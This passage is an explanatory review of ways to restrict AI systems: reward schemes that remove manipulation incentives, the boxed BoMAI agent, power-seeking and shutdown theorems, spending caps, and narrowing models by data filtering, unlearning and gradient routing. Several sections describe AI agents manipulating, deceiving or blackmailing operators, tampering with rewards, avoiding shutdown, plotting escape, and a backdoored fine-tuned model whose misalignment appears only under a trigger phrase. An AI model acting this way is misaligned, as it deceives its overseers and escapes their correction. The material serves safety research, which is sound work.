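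Farquhar and colleagues' method changes how the training process scores an action. The designers first choose a default, such as a policy they trust, and estimate how the delicate part of the world would develop under it. They then score every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way, so an action gets credit only for what it achieves by means other than changing the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this "path-specific objective" has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part.

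In one toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed in the scoring, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

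The agent still responds to changes it didn't aim for. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 on a corrected score that subtracts 11 for pushing. The ordinary agent averaged −1 on the corrected score. Farquhar and colleagues see the agent's flexibility as an advantage, though it means the agent will use the results of an accident it caused.

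They then simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The designers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, because building loyalty through good recommendations seemed fair. Over 2,000 steps, systems with path-specific objectives changed users' preferences less than an ordinary system did and were about as accurate.

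Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate system causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A single example can prove instability, but they know of no good way to prove stability. They built the drift into the simulation, so the results can't show how much real recommender systems change people.

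The method also requires the designers to know what would have happened under the default. Beyond a single step, they can't learn this from experiments alone, although they can with a simulator. In the laboratory, the developers would need a model of the director to estimate what she would have believed if the system had behaved differently, although the agent itself might not need one. A cruder version assumes her beliefs stay as they were at the start, which avoids the prediction but is accurate only if her beliefs change little.

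### An agent that works one episode at a time

Designers can also limit the period over which an agent collects its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent is confined to a sealed room and has a short reward horizon, but what it knows and can learn isn't limited to a narrow domain.

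BoMAI runs on a computer in the room, with a human operator beside it. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise the reward in the current episode only.

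Even if BoMAI persuaded its operator to go out and seize a data centre for it, the episode would be over by the time he opened the door, so any power gained in the outside world would come too late to increase BoMAI's reward for that episode. In an incentive diagram, no path leads from the agent's decision through the outside world to the rewards it is maximising.

BoMAI has to learn how its reward is determined, though, and it could get this subtly wrong. It might treat its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the episode. It would then have an incentive to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one.

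Cohen and colleagues address this problem by making BoMAI favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the initial weight by a factor of about a thousand. A model that tracks events outside the room should need more memory than one in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens.

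"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, it proves that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches one. The paper also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some episodes.

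The theorem covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Their support for the memory assumption is indirect. They found that successful programs on a public set of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments, but this is only distantly related to tampered rewards. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it has to consider a vast range of possible worlds.

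BoMAI can still influence the operator, who is inside the room. His beliefs lie on a path from the agent's text to the reward he types in the same episode, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on them. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and that correctness affects the reward only as far as the operator can recognise it. They add that he is in the room because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, need a human judge, not as a safety measure.

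BoMAI's designers don't consider deception dangerous in this setting, because an agent with no ambitions outside the room gives people time to find the mistake and try again. A team that discovers a faulty answer could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against the new proposal, and judge later proposals better as a result. The designers take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI might threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after he left the room.

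The BoMAI paper's answer to deception works if people discover a bad answer before it does much damage. If a waste plant adopts an enzyme because BoMAI argued for it convincingly, people might discover the mistake only a year later. BoMAI wouldn't have aimed to cause the damage, but the damage wouldn't have lowered its score either.

The short horizon also makes it harder to score an answer well. Testing an enzyme with an instrument would be better than relying on the operator's judgment, but the system has to receive its reward before the door opens, and making and testing an enzyme can take days. The laboratory could put the equipment in the sealed room and keep the operator there until the test is done. Otherwise he has to judge the proposal by reading it, and the system's score depends on whether he finds it convincing.

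### Shutdown and the number of options

BoMAI gains nothing from the outside world because its reward stops at the end of the episode. An agent without that limit may have a reason to avoid shutdown under a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each state has a reward, and the best policy earns the highest long-run average reward. Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave.

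In a toy case, an agent can accept shutdown or keep running and settle in any of k other end states. Its goal is unknown, and each of the k + 1 end states is assumed to be equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best choice with probability 1/(k + 1). That probability is one half when k = 1 but only 1 per cent when k = 99, where an agent with a random goal would almost always do better by staying on.

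Turner and colleagues drop the assumption that goals are random in this way. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging them among the states. If an arrangement makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another end state makes the other state best. So at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown, and with two or more alternatives to shutdown, the tendency is only towards staying on. They illustrate this with the game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Under most rewards, the best policy therefore avoids dying, even if the rewards are nothing like the game's usual score.

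The number of outcomes an agent can reach, k, is usually smaller for a narrow system than for a general agent. A system that only returns a list of enzymes can bring about far fewer outcomes than an agent with email and a budget. But k depends on permissions as well as knowledge, so a general agent in a locked-down computer may have fewer options than a narrow program for breaking into networks.

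Reducing k also doesn't guarantee that an agent with a particular goal will accept shutdown. Even with only one alternative to shutdown, the agent's best policy is to stay on if that alternative is worth more to it. The probability of one half describes a developer's uncertainty about the goal, so a developer who can choose the goal may do better to make shutdown worth as much to the agent as anything else it could reach. Restriction can also remove the actions an agent would need to avoid shutdown, even if the agent still has a reason to avoid it. The toy case doesn't measure this separate benefit.

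Turner and colleagues caution that their results hold for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while real systems are rarely optimal and observe only part of their environment. Developers also don't choose rewards at random. Gaining power, which Turner and colleagues define roughly as the average reward an agent could achieve across many goals, is not always best. They construct an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is best with a probability of only one third, because it is a detour for most goals.

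Later work tries to extend the theory from optimal agents to trained ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), does this for learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramár that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also notes Turner's argument that trained systems don't optimise their reward, and leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

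### How tight a limit should be

Restricting a system also has a drawback, because the system may have better information than its operator about what the work requires. Economists study this trade-off as delegation. According to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), the theory is often said to begin with Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis, published in part in 1984. He considered someone who lets a better-informed agent decide but limits its options because the agent has aims of its own.

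Suppose the enzyme system orders its own reagents. The amount the work needs in a given week, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in thousands of pounds. Only the system can observe θ. The laboratory's loss is the square of the difference between the order and θ. The system's score is highest when it orders θ + b, where b is its bias, so with b = 0.2 it scores highest by ordering £200 more than the work needs.

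If the laboratory sets no limit, the system overspends by b every week and the loss is b², or 0.040. If the laboratory instead requires it to spend £500 every week, the loss is 1/12, or 0.083. The loss is smaller with full discretion because the system's knowledge removes more loss than its bias adds.

A cap on spending does better than both. The best cap is 1 − b, in this case £800. In weeks when the laboratory needs less than £600, the system orders what it prefers and overspends by £200. In all other weeks it orders £800, which may be too much or too little. The average need in those weeks is also £800, so the cap equals what the laboratory would order if it knew only that the need was above £600. The average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.029. This formula holds for b up to one half. Beyond that, the laboratory should order £500 itself.

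| Bias b | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

The best cap reduces the loss under full freedom by a fraction 4b/3, so it helps little with a nearly unbiased agent and a lot with a badly biased one. But if b = 0.2 and the operator believes the bias is 0.45, he will set a cap of £550, which is too tight and gives a loss of 0.047, more than with no cap. In this example any cap below £600 (in general, below 1 − 2b) is worse than no cap, while a cap that is somewhat too loose still helps.

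The best limit is not always a cap. In 2008 the economists Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out when the permitted decisions should form a single unbroken range. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their condition, which uses a quantity called the backward bias. For each state, this is the agent's preferred decision minus the average decision the operator would want in that state and all lower ones, multiplied by the probability of those states. If the backward bias is a strictly convex function of the state, the best set of permitted decisions contains no decision, one decision or an interval. In the reagent example the backward bias is θ²/2 + bθ, which is strictly convex, so the laboratory would gain nothing from a more complicated rule, such as allowing small and large orders but forbidding medium ones.

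These results depend on how the agent is biased. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers agents whose preferences don't depend on the state. If the system's score rises with every pound it spends, it orders up to the cap every week, whatever the work needs. The laboratory then learns nothing from its orders, and even the best cap does no better than a fixed order. An agent that accumulates resources for their own sake would behave like this, so a spending limit would contain it but wouldn't let its operators benefit from what it knows.

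When an agent makes more than one kind of decision, the operator can sometimes do better than capping each one separately. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives an example in which the agent is biased toward too much of two things by the same amount. When that bias is 2/3, the best rule fixes the total and lets the agent divide it. The laboratory could fix the combined budget for reagents and machine time in the same way, since the system is biased toward more of both but not toward one over the other.

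An operator may also not know how likely each state is, or how the bias varies across states. *Random Cap* (2026) studies rules that draw the cap at random to guard against the worst case, and warns that its results rely on squared losses and a constant bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) lets the bias grow with the state. In some cases the best rule then combines a default, a gap of forbidden actions and a random interval.

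The squared loss is probably the model's most doubtful assumption for AI safety. It makes an error of £400 four times as bad as one of £200, which is reasonable for buying reagents but not for an error that could end the operator's control. If a large overshoot could be catastrophic, the best cap would be tighter than 1 − b. The model also assumes that the limit holds, so the system can't split one order between two accounts or persuade the director to raise the cap. Unlike the off-switch game, in which a machine chooses whether to let a person switch it off, delegation gives the agent no say over its restriction.

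### What the undecidability proof leaves open

An operator who relies on a restriction would like proof that it can't fail. In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues used Turing's halting problem to show that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm. Their conclusion about superintelligence requires further assumptions, which a narrow system may not meet.

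Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input. A narrow system such as an enzyme predictor doesn't need this ability. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps for each output and then stops, so it is known to halt. Small size alone wouldn't make a program easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an abstract machine with only six working states that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops. Checking is easier when there is a known bound on how long a program runs and what it can do, and a short program may have no such bound.

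The halting-problem argument against containment relies on a demanding definition, under which a containment strategy must block the system whenever it would harm people and allow it to act in every other case. An operator can accept a weaker standard and run only programs that have been proved harmless. This would exclude many harmless programs that nobody has proved harmless, but it would never let a harmful one through if the proofs are sound. The halting problem does not rule out this approach. Restricting a system to a narrow domain makes the same tradeoff, because it forbids many harmless actions along with the dangerous ones.

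In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, and concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. But he grants that developers can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses from its source code, and calls such a program fully controllable and safe. The board has nine squares, each with three possible contents, so there are at most 19,683 positions and a checker can go through them all. Yampolskiy also distinguishes fixed narrow systems from those that keep learning, for which a proof may no longer hold after further training.

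The enzyme predictor falls between a program that plays noughts and crosses and a superintelligence. A protein 300 amino acids long has 20^300 possible sequences, because each position can hold any of 20 standard amino acids. That number is finite, so the halting problem is no obstacle, but no computer could check every sequence. Engineers could still prove some useful properties of the program without doing so, for example that it prints only the letters for amino acids and never opens a network connection. Such a proof would rule out a persuasive message in English or a copy of the program sent over the internet. It wouldn't show that none of the proteins is a toxin, because toxicity depends on what a protein does in a living body, which isn't part of the program.

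## How a model is made narrow and how well the limits hold

Engineers can hope to prove things about the enzyme predictor's output because its developers built it for proteins and nothing else. But Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best system in any particular domain is now a general one, and that developers who want a specialist usually take a general model and train it a little further on the special task. This fine-tuning adds skill in the domain without deliberately removing anything else, so the resulting model may be excellent at enzyme work and still be able to predict how people react to flattery.

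To make a model that lacks an ability, developers can choose training data so that the ability never forms, or try to remove it afterwards. Either way, they need to check that it's absent. Bad answers about a subject don't prove this, because the model may still have knowledge it doesn't show. Researchers therefore retrain the model on the subject and measure how much material it needs to regain the ability (relearning). If it needs about as much as a model that never knew the subject, the ability was probably gone.

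### Training on one domain from the start

The most direct method is to train only on data from the domain. This works for proteins, and Michaud and colleagues point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a large body of text. But some narrow skills may depend on simpler skills that are hard to learn from narrow data. Michaud and colleagues tested this possibility with an artificial task.

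Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first four digits are switches, and each switch has its own group of four digits among the 64 that follow. If only one switch is on, the network has to determine whether that switch's group contains an odd or even number of ones. For the group 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer is odd. If all four switches are on, the network has to do the same for all 16 digits together. This composite task is easy for a network that can already do the four simple ones. For example, if the groups are odd, even, odd and odd, the total must be odd.

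Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on equal amounts of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 learned the composite task, typically in under 200 million. When 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone, none learned it. The successful networks probably compute the four simple tasks' answers in one layer and combine them in the next. Consistent with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer succeeded, and they learned much more slowly.

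Anyone who wants a network that performs only the composite task therefore has to teach it the simple tasks too, which makes it broader than intended. The extra skills are harmless in this toy case, but a real system could need to learn to read English first, and would learn a lot about people in the process. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it's unclear how strong the effect is in real domains. For the enzyme laboratory, it would matter whether a system can learn to plan six months of experiments from laboratory records alone, and nobody has tried that.

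### Cutting down a general model

If broad training is unavoidable, developers could train a general model and then keep only the part they want. One way is pruning, in which they delete components of the network that contribute little to the wanted task, then usually repair the damage with some extra training on that task. Another is distillation, in which they train a second, often smaller, model to imitate the general one.

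Pruning would work perfectly if every skill had its own neurons. To test whether this is so, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of odd-or-even tasks, then pruned them to keep only one family. When they pruned as hard as they could while still being able to recover the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill too. How entangled the two skills were depended on the network's random starting values. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted task needs them, they could prune further, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

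They also compared pruning with the alternatives on more natural tasks. When the goal was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy, pruning a larger network gave a better trade-off between network size and training data than distillation or training from scratch. They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and retrained it on Python, aiming for a language model that predicts only Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python much better than models distilled from a larger Llama or trained from scratch. They describe this result as tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each model size.

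The Python result is encouraging for efficiency, but it's weak evidence for safety. After the repair training, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least for Python. So the targeted method hadn't found a separable set of Python neurons, and there is little reason to think it specifically removed other skills. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, which they list as a limitation. The "Python-only" model might still have other skills, such as writing a persuasive letter.

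### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Developers who want a model to read and write English but know nothing about one subject can remove text about that subject from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared models trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text.

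Their filter has two stages. A keyword check passes any document with fewer than two terms from a list, and more than 90 per cent of documents pass. The rest go to a small classifier, which the researchers trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards everything the keyword check catches, about 8 per cent of the main training text.

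WMDP-Bio, the standard test of the knowledge the filtered models were meant to lack, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25 per cent. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the test that scores each answer separately, so that a model can't compare the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

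The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates) and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't affect the filtered models, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, since somebody who can run a hundred steps can run more. They think suitable training material is the likelier obstacle. The WMDP tests and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

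Filtering gives no protection if the model receives the missing information along with the question. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models on these with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences that they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. A filtered model can still read and reason about whatever it is given, so the limit also depends on its permissions, such as access to a search engine.

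Filtering out whole documents is crude, because an article about a town's history may contain two sentences about treating cholera. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. A classifier marks the unwanted tokens, which are then either excluded from the training signal or replaced with a blank. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they removed medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology.

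The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because larger models learn more from small amounts of text, so filters might have been expected to work less well on them. However, Rathi and Radford removed a subject with a fairly clear border, and their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

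### Removing an ability after training

A developer has to choose the filter before training starts, and changing it means retraining from the beginning. Unlearning takes less computation because it starts with a finished model. The developer trains the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted ability and to keep doing well on everything else. One method makes the model's predictions on the unwanted examples as uncertain as possible. Another, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal activity on those examples in a random direction.

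An ability that has been trained out of a model usually comes back after very little retraining. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. The researchers trained one model on English and Korean and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. No test of its answers would have found any Korean, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

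The first model's parameters evidently still held the knowledge of Korean, even though its outputs no longer showed it. An operator who buys a narrowed model and tests it by asking questions can therefore find abilities that remain, but can't confirm from failed answers that an ability is gone.

One remedy is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a fresh network. The fresh network copies only the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't pick up the hidden ability. Lee and colleagues found that this slowed the relearning of Korean, and of multiplication and division in models meant to keep addition and subtraction. In some cases the distilled models resisted retraining about as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data. The outcome depended on how cleanly unlearning had separated the unwanted ability from the wanted ones, and was worse when the model being distilled had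 lost much of its addition and subtraction along with the multiplication.

Starting again from random parameters takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network only partly. If θ stands for the parameters after unlearning and N for random noise, the damaged network has parameters

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old network is lost and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is completely random. Distillation then repairs the wanted abilities. Higher values of α made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and people had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

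The results were less impressive on a real model. Lee and colleagues used the method to remove weapons-related knowledge from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but it scored 4.88 per cent lower on a broad test of knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between lost general knowledge and resistance to relearning. Lee and colleagues suspect that they didn't distil for long enough, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. Companies often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

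### Giving the unwanted knowledge a place of its own

Unlearning is difficult because ordinary training spreads knowledge across the whole network. Gradient routing prevents this by reserving some parameters for the unwanted subject. Training examples on that subject can change only the reserved parameters, which developers delete after training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested the idea on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to decide what to route. After deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was higher by 0.182 on hazardous biology and by 0.032 on general educational text.

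Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere developed this into a method called selective gradient masking. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words in a text to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 other units. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only this reserved part. The researchers switched it off while training on some of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

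The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, a model processed 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish, all of which a filter would have let through. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had processed about one million tokens of it. Leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

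In the Wikipedia experiment, the routed model needed 92 million tokens of biology to regain the level of an unfiltered model. A model trained with a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount, and one trained with a filter that removed only biology articles needed 85 million. After ordinary unlearning, a model needed only 13 million. Biology made up about 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion tokens in the training data, or roughly 137 million, so the routed model needed about two thirds as much biology as an ordinary model is trained on, and the unlearned model less than a tenth. Routing required about 5 or 6 per cent more computation for the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues treat the results as a proof of concept, because their models were small and they measured prediction error, not dangerous abilities.

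Removable parts also let a developer offer differently restricted versions of one model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, so a hospital could receive virology without cybersecurity. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. When only half the training data was labelled, the method removed more of the model's ability in the excluded subjects than filtering did. With the relevant modules off, the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training, while a model trained on filtered data did as well as one 85 per cent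 of the way through.

The 60 per cent figure may look high for a missing ability because much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is general English, which the model was meant to keep. Roland and colleagues think this explains why removal looks more complete in larger models, where more of the remaining improvement comes from the subject itself. They retrained their models on only about half a million tokens per subject, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation. Anyone who holds the complete model can switch a module back on, so for them the restriction is as easy to lift as a permission, but it is much harder to lift for someone who receives the model with the module deleted.

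All of these routing methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. They add new experts and train them on hazardous text, while training the original experts on general text so that their hazardous knowledge fades. Then they remove the new experts and use light unlearning to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remains. On Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the score on a general test by less than 3.

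After a further 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, that model's score on hazardous biology rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. With the best of the competing unlearning methods, the score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2. The comparison is not entirely direct, because developers reattach the removable experts for this later training, where they can absorb newly learned biology, and cut them out again before release. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the limits survive a developer's own updates, but weaker evidence of how well they would survive if a stranger retrained the released model without those experts.

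### How much retraining the limits withstood

The figures below come from models of different sizes that were retrained in different ways, so only rows from the same experiment are directly comparable.

| Experiment | Method | Retraining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering | 305 million tokens on the removed subject | Still resistant when the test ended |
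| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Routing, or strict filtering | 92 million tokens of biology | Back to the level of an unfiltered model |
| Same experiment | Unlearning | 13 million tokens of biology | Back to the level of an unfiltered model |
| Jin and colleagues, 35 billion parameters | Removable experts | 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning | Test score up from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent |
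| Same experiment | Unlearning | 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning | Test score up from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent |

Wherever researchers used retraining to compare unlearning on its own with filtering or routing, unlearning held up worst. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't control later training. An operator who keeps a model private can forbid retraining on the missing subject, but will probably still update the model for other reasons. Training on encyclopedia text showed that an update can weaken a safeguard even when it is unrelated to the subject.

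### Removing facts and removing general skills

Virology and medicine are bodies of knowledge, but an agent's ability to manipulate or escape depends more on general skills, such as planning, modelling people and working with computers.

Some of the experiments did remove skills (Korean, Spanish, Lisp and long division), which require more than stored facts. But examples of these skills are easy to recognise, and a simple program can pick out Korean text. No program can pick out all the text that teaches a model how people think, which includes novels, complaints to airlines, court judgments and scientists' replies to reviewers. A filter strict enough to remove all of it would leave very little prose.

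None of these researchers tried to remove planning or the ability to model people. The most relevant evidence concerns toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but fails for propensities such as toxicity, which don't require it. Planning is a skill rather than a propensity, so their hypothesis doesn't strictly cover it. But models also learn planning from examples throughout the training data, so filtering would probably work badly on it too.

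Roland and colleagues similarly say that their own method and its competitors may be unable to separate wanted from unwanted abilities cleanly when the two overlap a lot. Michaud and colleagues say the problem depends on what makes a model general. If the model has learned a large collection of separate procedures, developers should be able to move the useful ones into a smaller model, but if its ability comes from a single unified algorithm, it may be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right.

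Removing knowledge looks most practical for cybersecurity, because the subject has its own literature and matters directly for escape through software. Roland and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both included it, but they measured what the models had lost by prediction error and multiple-choice questions, which don't show whether a model could still escape from a badly configured computer. A model that keeps general programming skill might work out some attacks from documentation it finds while running.

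Training on domain data that contains no ordinary prose is the simplest way to keep a model from manipulating people, and still the most promising. The filtering experiments suggest that what a model never learned is hard to add later. A protein model, for example, would have to learn human language before it could learn to flatter users. But this method works only for domains that a system can learn without broad training, and the odd-or-even experiment shows that there may be fewer such domains than it seems.

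### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow task can greatly change its behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI, but afterwards the model sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice to people with everyday problems. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. A version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50 per cent for some models.

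When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the same code produced no broad misalignment, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something from the original examples about the kind of assistant that would quietly write such code.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern associated with villainous characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, in models as small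 as half a billion parameters. Some of the same researchers then tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. They had to add a penalty to confine the harm to that subject, because being harmful in general was easier for the model to learn.

These findings are limited because the training examples were harmful by design. Even so, most answers in the original GPT-4o experiment were still acceptable, including on questions chosen to bring out the problem. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on accurate enzyme records has much less reason to worry. The effect also depends on the model's existing breadth, since a model trained only on proteins has not learned about harmful characters it could imitate.

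How well a general model does a narrow job, though, is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That version gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the phrase was present, so an operator who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

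## Whether narrow systems manipulate people

Restricting a system to a narrow domain protects operators from manipulation only if manipulation requires abilities outside that domain. Developers can keep human language out of a model's training data, but some ways of influencing people don't require language.

### The argument that strong persuasion needs a general mind

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page in the book's online supplement, discusses an idea that senior people in the field had suggested to them. A company would use an AI with great rhetorical skill to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would supposedly be safe because it would only talk.

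The supplement's first objection is ethical, but its main argument is that such an AI wouldn't be safe. People would be wary of an AI known for convincing anyone of anything, and if one leader's views changed completely after talking to it, few others would agree to talk to it. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict many possible reactions to whatever it might say and find a way to bring about an unlikely outcome. It would therefore need to be able to think at least every thought that people can. Developers train such systems without designing their inner workings, so they couldn't limit this ability to predicting people. Just as an AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, a system this persuasive would probably be able to work out that escaping its operators would serve its goals.

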